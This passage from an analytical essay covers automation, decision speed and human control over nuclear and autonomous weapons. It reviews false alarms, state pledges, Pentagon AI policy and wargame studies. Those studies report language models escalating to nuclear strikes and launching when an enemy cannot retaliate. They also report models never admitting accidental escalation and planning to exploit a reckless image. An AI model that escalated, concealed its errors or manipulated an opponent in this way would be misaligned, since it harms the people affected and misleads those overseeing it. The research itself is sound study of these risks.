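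Governments can also agree in advance how to notify each other of an accident. The National Security Archive has published a 1976 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on messages for nuclear incidents. Such messages take minutes at best. Two governments could let their machines exchange a signal to stop shooting, but each would worry that the other might send it only to get in a few unanswered shots.

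### The accidents we know about

| Error | Time people had | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| False attack, November 1979 | Eight minutes until NORAD was confident | Radar sites saw nothing |
| False attack, June 3, 1980 | Minutes | Sensors saw nothing, and the numbers made no sense |
| Petrov's alarm, 1983 | A few minutes | His judgment |
| Tornado, 2003 | About a minute | Nothing |
| Hornet, 2003 | Seconds | Nothing |
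| Chinese ship, 2026 | Probably hours | A late check of the original intelligence |
| Stock-market crash, 2010 | Too little to intervene | A five-second pause for every E-Mini trader |

Outcomes were usually better when people had more time, but these cases are a biased sample. If one of the nuclear alarms had led to war, few people would have survived to study the others. The GAO counted five alarms between October 1979 and June 1980 that reached senior officers. If each had carried a 10% chance of nuclear war, the chance of all five ending safely would still have been 59%.

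The air defense cases we know about are biased in the opposite direction, toward failures. The Patriot shootdowns became famous because people died, but probably no one would have heard about a crew that correctly ignored a false target. We therefore can't use these accidents to calculate how often people catch machine errors.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, pointed out that the American alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. Such a coincidence was plausible. In March 1980, less than three months before the chip began adding 2s to NORAD's messages, the Soviet Union fired four missiles from submarines in a training exercise, and one of them briefly looked as though it might be heading for the United States.

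The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came in peacetime, when officers had good reason to doubt that an attack was coming. The Patriot crews were at war and expected missiles. A crisis between two automated forces would be more like what the Patriot crews faced, because operators would have less time to check a warning and be more willing to believe it.

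## What simulated crises and experiments show

Researchers can run a simulated crisis repeatedly and change one detail each time, which is impossible with a real event such as the false alarm of June 1980. They have tested whether AI models escalate crises and whether people follow a machine's advice when it is wrong, with mixed results on both. They have much less evidence on whether having less time to decide makes either problem worse, although the argument about decision speed depends on whether it does.

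### Twenty-one nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a simulation that made headlines in 2026. In each game, two language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played each of the others six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The two countries loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, while Beta has 347 warheads and a much larger army. On each turn, a model assesses the situation, predicts its opponent's move, announces what it intends to do, and then chooses an action, which may differ from the one it announced. Both sides choose at the same time.

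The actions form a ladder of 30 steps, adapted from one by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. Payne scored them from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. Limited nuclear use is at 450. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached 450 or higher. The exception was a game in which GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went further than announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. (Two of the steps above 450 are threats against cities, so the number of games with an actual nuclear strike could be slightly lower than 20.)

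All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Models reached it three times, and only Gemini chose it. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of tactical strikes in one game and a final warning in the other, and a rule of the simulation turned both into all-out attacks. The rule gave every nuclear-level move a 5% to 15% chance of going one to three steps further than the model had chosen.

No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times.

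### What the rules rewarded

The scoring explains some of this. After each turn, the side that had chosen the higher step gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. In Claude's game against itself, one side was 3.95 points behind on turn five but won on turn seven by threatening the other's cities while the other made a milder threat.

In Powell's model of nuclear crises, leaders back down when a bad settlement would be better for them than a war. Players in Payne's simulated crises had little reason to back down, because one side's gain was always the other's loss and peace earned neither side any points. Their refusal to concede is therefore weak evidence about what an AI model would advise a government that wanted to avoid a war.

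The models behaved differently under the same rules, so the rules can't fully explain their behavior. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost all four it played against the other models.

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) object to treating such simulations as wargames. They argue that a wargame exists to study how people make decisions under pressure, whereas a game between language models produces data only about language models. They also suggest that the models escalate because their training material would give them a distorted picture of how leaders think. Published work on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons.

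Their first point is right about human crises, but how models behave still matters if officers ask them for advice. Their explanation is plausible but untested. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game, in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they argue that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation.

The accidents in Payne's games are more directly relevant to flash war. At least one occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The model responsible had information that its move had gone further than intended, and the prompts suggested that it consider telling its opponent, but no model ever did. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate aggression, and some models planned to exploit the impression that they were reckless. If states ever let models handle crisis messages, they shouldn't assume that a model will admit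 a mistake unless someone has trained or instructed it to.

### What a deadline does

Payne's most striking result concerns deadlines. Nine games had no deadline beyond a 40-turn maximum, while twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won.

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2: wins and losses | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| GPT-5.2: average step on the ladder | 78 | 200 |
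| Claude: wins and losses | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| Claude: average step | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini: wins and losses | 1–3 | 3–5 |
| Gemini: average step | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. All six of its wins came in the eight games with a deadline, and the chance of that would be about 3% if deadlines made no difference. But the average actions of Claude and Gemini barely changed, so the experiment found a large effect in only one of the three models.

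The games with deadlines also used different scenarios from those without. Games without a deadline were about alliances and rising powers, while those with one were about scarce minerals, a feared first strike, the survival of a regime and a military standoff. GPT-5.2 might therefore have escalated because a prompt said its government was about to fall, rather than because of the deadline. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadline and the scenario. He reports that in some early rounds without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 de-escalated even when the prompt said that survival required striking first. That supports his view that the deadline mattered, but he gives no figures for those rounds.

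A bigger problem with applying the result to decision speed is that the deadline didn't give the models less time to think. They went through the same stages of reasoning on the last turn as on the first, but nothing could happen after the last turn. When GPT-5.2 was losing a resource game on the final turn, it wrote that "there is no future turn to recover" and chose a limited nuclear strike.

Suppose a strike in a simulated crisis gains 5 points now, but the enemy's retaliation will cost 8 points next turn. A sensible player holds back if the game continues but strikes on the last turn, no matter how long they have to decide. Real leaders have to live with what happens after the crisis, so a short decision time doesn't remove the cost of retaliation as the end of a game does.

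Some real situations come close to having such a deadline. A government that expects to lose all its missiles when the enemy's warheads land can only use them before then. A government whose submarines would survive doesn't face that deadline. Payne's deadlines are therefore better evidence about vulnerable forces than about fast ones, and they suggest that a model advising a government with vulnerable forces might recommend using them.

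### Told to strike first

One of Payne's scenarios tested the fear of being struck first almost directly. In the prompt, the enemy was in the final stages of preparing a massive nuclear attack. The side that struck first would probably survive and dominate, while the side that hesitated faced annihilation. The chance to act would end within 12 to 15 turns.

Under Schelling's formula, striking is the better choice here because the prompt makes an enemy attack nearly certain and the loss from waiting enormous. A model that attacks is roughly following the prompt, so its behavior is less informative than that of a model that holds back.

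Playing against Gemini, Claude wrote that another part of its briefing rated confidence in the intelligence as only moderate, with significant gaps, and that acting on bad intelligence could start the war it was meant to prevent. Claude opened by pulling its forces back. Gemini de-escalated in response, and Claude then built up pressure gradually and won. The predicted annihilation never came, because Payne scored this scenario on territory, like the others.

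Gemini behaved very differently against GPT-5.2, launching an all-out attack on turn four. Its stated reason was that GPT-5.2 had announced a final nuclear warning three turns in a row while using more and more nuclear force, which Gemini took as cover for a larger strike. With the same prompt, then, Gemini de-escalated when its opponent was patient and attacked when its opponent made threats. This is what one would expect from Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack, though the evidence comes from very few games.

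Payne also reports that the designated aggressor won 56% of the games between different models, and describes this as a modest first-mover advantage. The result is weak evidence about striking first, because both sides moved simultaneously on every turn. The aggressor was only the side that Payne had told to press for gains, and it was always Alpha, which had more than five times as many warheads as its opponent. The 56% also represents only 10 wins in 18 games, and a fair coin would land heads at least 10 times in 18 tosses about 41% of the time.

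### The same model in different tests

Older models had also escalated in simulations. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and used a single model for all eight countries in each simulation. All five escalated to some extent in ways that were hard to predict, and most escalated even when the simulation began without a conflict. The models tended to enter arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

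A separate model described the results of each day's actions. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that a language model used as a referee in this way helps decide what happens in the game and can itself add escalation. He argues that no such wargame should inform military planning unless its users can show, in a form others can audit, that it is safe to rely on.

Newer models are far more restrained in some tests. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, about half of them on escalation. Varying the country and the wording and asking every question five times produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. They recommended nuclear threats more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending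 on the model.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found nearly the opposite in a board game with nine models. After nine scripted rounds of escalation, each model chose an action for the tenth and last round. Only its own side had nuclear weapons, so launching them guaranteed victory with no retaliation. Several models launched nearly every time, even when they were already winning easily.

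GPT-5.2 took part in three of these experiments, which makes it possible to compare how one model behaves in different settings.

| Test | Situation | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One question, with a choice of five responses | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | A contest of up to 40 turns | Reached the level of nuclear use in 17% of games |
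| Payne, deadline | A contest with a fixed last turn | Reached it in 100% of games |
| Touchent | The last round, against an enemy that can't retaliate | Launched in 93% to 100% of runs |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, since a long game offers many more chances to use nuclear weapons than a single question. But the differences are too large for that to explain them fully. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons most readily when the rules rewarded winning and left no time for retaliation. This suggests that some models will escalate when the task rewards it, so the claim that "models choose escalation" is too broad.

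Fear may add to this. Jensen and colleagues told models that the country's survival was in danger and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of answers choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use rose by about four percentage points for GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model GLM, and by eight for DeepSeek. The other five models showed no significant change.

The country the model was advising mattered more. On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), a blog post, asked newer models whether to destroy a missile battery when the strike would save 1,000 of their own civilians and kill 1,000 of the enemy's. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck China in 10 of 12 runs when it led the United States, but never struck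 the United States when it led China. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 didn't show this pattern. The samples were small, but the result shows why two rivals using the same model couldn't assume it would be equally cautious for both.

Inconsistent answers are a more practical problem for a military staff. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, all five answers to the same question matched only 43% of the time. For about a quarter of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks once cannot tell that the next answer might differ. Asking five times would take little longer and reveal many of these disagreements, so a model's speed can help users notice that it is unreliable.

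### Do people go along with the machine?

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) is based on a wargame in which people played out a future confrontation in East Asia. To signal resolve, players changed how much autonomy their systems had, and the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation, as Altmann and Sauer predict. But a single wargame can show only that such escalation is conceivable. To show that speed was the cause, RAND would have needed to run the same crisis repeatedly with slower systems.

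CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* concludes that an imbalance in AI capabilities is unlikely to change how risky either side considers escalation. But it warns that a state trying to disable its rival's algorithms might blind the rival and trigger an automated system like Dead Hand.

Experiments on automation bias examine a smaller part of the problem, how a person decides whether to accept a machine's advice. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries in a study published in 2024. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026).

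Participants had to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They had five practice rounds and then ten real ones, with 10 or 7 seconds to look at each aircraft. After they answered, they usually received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from either an AI or a human analyst. The survey described this adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. Participants could then change their answer.

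In the 2024 study, people who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and those who knew the most were better at judging when to use it. This resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

In the West Point study, Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public group. The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as thoroughly tested, whether it was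 a person or a machine.

It is less clear why the cadets did better. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, which is close to guessing between two answers. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, but Kahn and colleagues adjusted for this and still found a gap. They estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. Knowledge and experience of AI made no significant difference in that analysis, so the study can't show that the academy's teaching about AI helped.

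Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45% of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. That figure may be too high, because the number of trials they counted is about what one would expect if they had included every easy round with AI advice. Some of the people who "rejected" correct advice may therefore already have had the right answer and kept it. Still, rejecting correct information can be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct information from the ship's combat system.

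These results count against the idea that a person in the loop will approve whatever the machine recommends. However, the task made independence unusually easy, because participants committed to their own answer before they saw the advice and could check the advice against a picture. The analysts and officers who acted on the false report about the Chinese ship's cargo started from the machine's version. Cadets answering a survey for a few bonus points may also behave differently from exhausted officers who have watched a system be right 200 times in a row. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues review found that people make more mistakes from over-relying on automation when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

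The experiment's design suggests a quick way to improve human checks on machine decisions. Requiring operators to record their own judgment before they see the machine's recommendation would give them something to compare it with. This step took at most 10 seconds in the experiment. There would be time for it when planning an air campaign, but probably not on a ship with 15 seconds to stop a missile.

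### Does less time make it worse?

The aircraft experiment used time limits of 7 and 10 seconds, but Kahn and colleagues report no separate result for the 7-second rounds. The rounds also varied in how much of the aircraft was visible, so simply comparing the 7-second and 10-second rounds could confuse the effect of time with the effect of visibility.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested the effect of time pressure more directly, in pathology, where software helps people assess tissue samples. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, time pressure didn't make automation bias more frequent, but it did seem to make the resulting errors more severe. It also clearly hurt people's performance when they worked without AI, and less clearly when they had its help. If the same held in the military, a rushed operator might do better with a machine on average, but worse when the machine was badly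 wrong. However, pathologists face no enemy and can usually ask for a second opinion.

Reasoning at greater length doesn't necessarily make models themselves more cautious. In Touchent's board game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs when it was already winning. When Touchent told it to write out all its analysis in English, it launched in 93%. When the instruction specified Japanese instead, it launched in 37% and was more likely to bring up the moral consequences of killing millions of people. This is one model in an artificial game, but the content of its reasoning clearly mattered more than whether it had room to reason.

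The claim that shorter time makes people or models more dangerous therefore has the weakest experimental support of the three. None of these studies varied decision time against an opponent. Payne varied how much of the game was left, the pathology experiment varied time but had no opponent, and Schwartz and Horowitz's survey on automated nuclear threats varied who would carry out the threat. The claim could still be true, since people make worse decisions when they are rushed, and the Patriot crews had too little time to discover their mistakes.

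A better test would give officers the same ambiguous missile warning and either two minutes or twenty to respond. Half of each group would see a recommendation from a model that is sometimes wrong. Some officers would have to approve a response, while others could only cancel an automatic one. If the officers with two minutes made more mistakes only when they relied on the model, better training and independent checks might be enough. If they made more mistakes either way, officers would need more time to decide, or forces that could survive an attack long enough to give them that time.

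## What states have agreed to and what they have built

Seven of the nine states with nuclear weapons have publicly supported keeping people in control of their use. None of the seven has accepted a limit on how quickly its forces may decide to fire, and most of the pledges are loose enough to permit extensive automation. Pledges on conventional weapons are weaker still, and governments are spending much more on autonomous systems than when the debate began.

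### The nuclear pledges

In August 2022, the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) review conference. They promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet from the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, lists this promise alongside those of other governments.

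The word "informing" extends the pledge to steps before the president decides. An officer who judges whether a missile warning is credible informs that decision, so on a natural reading the three governments promised to keep a person in that job too.

In the narrower US–China statement of November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". A country could automate the warning, the briefing and the launch crews' work and still comply, as long as a person made that decision.

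| State | Latest public position | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | May 2026: a human in the loop "in all cases" | Informing and executing the president's decisions |
| Britain and France | The 2022 pledge; Britain also promises human political control "at all times" | Informing and executing |
| China | The 2024 statement; a November 2025 white paper says people must bear ultimate responsibility | The decision, plus a general promise about weapons |
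| Russia | 2026: human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role" | No particular step |
| India | February 2026: decisions will stay under human control | The decision |
| Pakistan | Supports human control and urges all nuclear states to endorse it | The decision; it also endorsed a 2024 summit text on informing and executing |
| North Korea | No pledge | Nothing |
| Israel | No pledge | Nothing |

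The American promise of 2022 applied to "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The 2026 version leaves those words out, so a government lawyer could argue that one officer somewhere in the warning process would now be enough, though the change may just be tighter editing. Congress set a lower bar in the defense act for 2025, which requires "positive human actions" only in carrying out the president's decision.

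Israel doesn't acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it can hardly promise how it would use them. North Korea's silence is more worrying because of a law it passed in September 2022. If an attack endangers the command system for its nuclear forces, the law calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance. This probably means officers would have standing orders to fire, since there is no public evidence of a North Korean machine that could launch on its own. But an enemy planning to kill the country's leader can't be sure there isn't one, which is presumably why North Korea published the law.

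The pledges are political statements. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow letting a machine launch nuclear weapons but haven't formally committed to renouncing it.

These pledges are easy to make partly because leaders don't want to give up control over nuclear weapons anyway. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that only the chairman of China's Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, has the authority to launch the country's nuclear weapons. An autocrat who distrusts his generals has little reason to trust a program that they run. The pledges are more believable because leaders already wanted to keep this control, but for the same reason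 they are poor evidence that states will accept a disadvantage for the sake of human control.

The pledges also set no minimum time for the human decision. A president still counts as a human in the loop if software assesses the warning and chooses the response, and the president has four minutes to approve it.

### What real control would take

In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, argued that the most serious nuclear risks may come from AI that changes what commanders believe and speeds up their decisions. He worries more about the information that reaches the president than about who controls the launch. He included AI in conventional intelligence and command systems, because nuclear decision-makers also rely on those systems and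 no nuclear pledge covers them.

Accounts differ on how much the US military uses AI in its nuclear work. In March 2026 Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, told Congress that AI was "now integral" to his command's mission and helped interpret large streams of data. But Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judged that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, behind planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Both could be right, since a command can use AI for much of its analysis without giving it any role in launch orders.

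In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026), Daryl Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association, proposes rules to make human control effective in practice. He asks nuclear states to build "firebreaks" into their command systems to automatically block any step toward nuclear use that no person had approved. AI that helps with early warning would have no physical connection to launch systems. Militaries would not use AI to choose targets for nuclear war plans or to pick new ones during a war. Governments would report regularly on the AI tools in their nuclear command systems to a standing group of experts. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball also proposes independent audits.

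During the false alarm of June 3, 1980, NORAD's faulty chip had no connection to any missile, so the physical separation that Kimball wants was already in place. That separation kept the fault from launching anything, but Zbigniew Brzezinski still nearly advised the president to retaliate. A rule requiring every warning to show the president which sensors agree and which don't would have helped more that night.

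Kimball also wants states to abandon plans for prompt nuclear retaliation. This would probably do more than any of his rules about software, but it is the hardest to achieve, since launch on warning has stayed in American plans for decades.

The association is working with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network on a list of specific safeguards. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes a plan to test the safeguards for American use first, in tabletop exercises, and then ask experts on other nuclear states whether they would work there. The order matters because those states organize launch decisions differently. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a SIPRI report, found that states don't even share definitions of "human in the loop" or "human control".

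In December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a nonbinding resolution urging nuclear states to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control over command systems that use AI.

### Poseidon

Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone, shows how much a pledge can leave open. President Vladimir Putin said in October 2025 that Russia had launched one from a submarine and started its reactor in the water for the first time. Outside experts still disagree about how fast and deep it can travel, and nobody has shown that it can navigate to a distant target.

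Poseidon has little to do with fast decisions. At 100 kilometers an hour, which would be very fast for something underwater, it would take two and a half days to cover 6,000 kilometers. A ballistic missile covers a similar distance in less than half an hour. Russia apparently wants a weapon that American missile defenses can't stop, and in that respect Poseidon supports the survivability argument.

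Once launched, a drone running deep would struggle to receive an order to turn back, because radio signals travel poorly through seawater. Russia hasn't explained how its commanders would recall one. If the war ended on the first day, the weapon might still be on its way on the third. Russia could truthfully say that human judgment had played a decisive role, because a person had ordered the launch, but a pledge about the decision to use a weapon doesn't settle who controls it for the next 60 hours.

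### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on conventional autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. Its central rule requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

A commander can exercise judgment without approving each shot. Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack air-defense radars in a stretch of desert for two hours, after checking that no civilians or friendly forces are there. The drone then finds three radars and destroys them without further approval. The Pentagon can treat the commander's judgment about the target type, place and time as appropriate, and the directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack after the drone detects a target.

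US policy also requires the military to test autonomous weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. Operators need training and a clear way to switch it on and off. For most new autonomous weapons, senior civilian officials and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the project before development starts and again before troops get the weapon.

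Supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases, such as Phalanx, do not need that senior review. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive it for urgent military need. A war that makes speed valuable is likely to create such a need, so the review is easiest to waive when it would cause the most delay.

The directive is also only a policy, so a defense secretary can replace it without a vote in Congress. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days after changing it. A rival government that was reassured by the directive might learn of a change a month late, if Congress made the notice public at all.

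### The Pentagon's push for speed in 2026

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy to make the US military "AI-first". Its projects include drone swarms, AI agents for managing battles, and software that turns intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years. Hegseth wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that a system sometimes does the wrong thing.

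Most of this is about how quickly the military adopts software, not how quickly it decides to shoot. A force could install a new planning model every month and still require a colonel's approval for each strike. But the two are connected through testing. A model that arrives 30 days after its release leaves little time to test how it behaves against a live enemy, which Directive 3000.09 requires for weapons. The strategy also created a board that could waive non-statutory internal requirements that slow down AI projects, such as the directive's senior review.

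The strategy led to a fight with Anthropic, the company whose Claude models the military was already using on classified networks. Hegseth had ordered that new AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models weren't reliable enough to select and attack targets with no person involved, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defense.

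The Pentagon replied that it had no plans to use Claude for either purpose and that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations it would support. That is a reasonable position for a military, since a commander doesn't want to learn of a contractor's objections during combat. On February 27, about an hour before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic to give in, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. After the deadline, Hegseth moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that an enemy might exploit. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. American staffs used Claude for the bombing of Iran, which began the day after Trump's order.

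OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon that same weekend. According to the terms it published, the military won't use its models to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. But Directive 3000.09 doesn't generally require a person to approve each attack, so the restriction may apply in few cases. OpenAI said that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at the time, so its limits would hold even if the Pentagon later changed its policy.

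The two sides disagreed more about who could remove the requirement for human approval than about whether to remove it now. A restriction in a private contract is one of the few that a defense secretary can't lift with a memo. But the secretary can choose another supplier, and a rival government can't see the contract's terms.

Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30 at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia. Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026) reports that a four-star officer would lead the command, which is meant to spread autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces, and that the Pentagon had asked for $74 billion for drones and defenses against them, about triple its earlier spending. Hegseth promised "the fastest peacetime shift in modern military history", according to Weeks (2026) in *Pentagon Announces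 Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. The Pentagon hopes to open the command by October 2027, but Congress has to approve it first. Each of the services will set up its own branch of the command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

The command's stated purpose is again to buy faster. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, writes that it is meant to fix an acquisition system that can't keep up with technology. This doesn't require delegating more decisions to machines, but large numbers of drones can still lead to more delegation, since a commander short of operators will be tempted to approve whole missions instead of single shots.

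### What Beijing and Moscow say about speed

In 2016, Robert Work worried that the United States might face a rival "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are". Chinese and Russian texts give that worry some support, but less than American officials often suggest.

China wrote in its 2019 defense white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", meaning war that depends on AI. Some Chinese officers have gone much further. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, reported in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that several expected combat to become too fast for human minds to follow, so that people would have to leave much of it to machines. They were writing as individuals, and armies everywhere publish speculative essays like theirs. The essays show that the idea has a following in China, but they are not evidence that commanders have orders to act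 on it.

In UN talks, China has supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. A 2018 position paper listed their features, including that no person could intervene at any point and that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. A drone with a working recall button wouldn't meet this definition. China can therefore support the ban and still build nearly any autonomous weapon a military would want, since few commanders want a weapon they can't switch off.

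China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, and its leaders long accepted that they would retaliate slowly. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook by the Chinese army's main research academy, discussed a faster option, in which China could launch its nuclear missiles after confirming that an enemy had fired nuclear missiles at it but before they landed. A person would still make the decision but would have only minutes to do so.

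Russia's official policy includes a similar option. Under the nuclear doctrine Putin approved in November 2024, Russia may use nuclear weapons if it has reliable information about a mass launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that are crossing its border. Ukraine had by then sent large numbers of drones into Russia without provoking a nuclear response, so the condition clearly isn't an automatic trigger. But to apply it, Russian warning officers would have to judge a kind of attack that can look ambiguous for longer than a volley of ballistic missiles.

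Russia's statements on conventional weapons leave it free to decide how much human control to keep. In December 2024 it told the UN that human control over weapons with AI was "an important constraint". In the same document, which the Arms Control Association summarizes, it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" or "forms and degree of human involvement" into international agreements, because international law doesn't define them. The objection has some merit, but states would normally define such terms in an agreement, and Russia has also resisted negotiating one.

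Each of these governments can find a reason to hurry in the others' texts. A Chinese planner who reads Hegseth's line about moving fast and imperfect alignment has better evidence of American intentions than Work had of Chinese ones. Even a state that doesn't want to dominate may delegate decisions to machines if it has a modest suspicion that its rival has done so. Slogans about speed could easily raise that suspicion, even if they refer mainly to procurement.

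### The Shenzhen understanding

When Trump and Xi met at the White House in September 2026, Xi urged that AI stay "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

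This goes beyond the 2024 statement because it isn't limited to nuclear weapons, but it is also much vaguer. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Bessent's fuller remark that superintelligence, the Trump administration's preferred name for advanced AI, "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". A week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

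The understanding might allow humans on the loop as well as in it, since a person who watches a screen and can press a stop button is "involved". The word "major" leaves a larger gap. A planned air campaign is clearly a major action, but both governments would want to approve one themselves anyway. A flash war would start with something minor, such as one drone firing at another, and grow within seconds through replies that each looked small and defensive. The machines would already have escalated the exchange into a major action before anyone could call it one.

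### Six days in Geneva

Most countries want binding rules. In the autumn of 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reported the latest General Assembly vote, in which about five in six UN members backed the resolution. The assembly can only make recommendations, so attention turned to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as land mines and blinding lasers. Its members met in Geneva in November for a review conference.

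*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposed wording changed over a week of talks. Løvold clearly favors a treaty, but his account of the drafts is detailed. Russia began by blocking the agenda on Monday. A clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year. By Thursday night, delegates had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday someone suggested a "framework protocol", but nobody seemed able to explain what the term meant.

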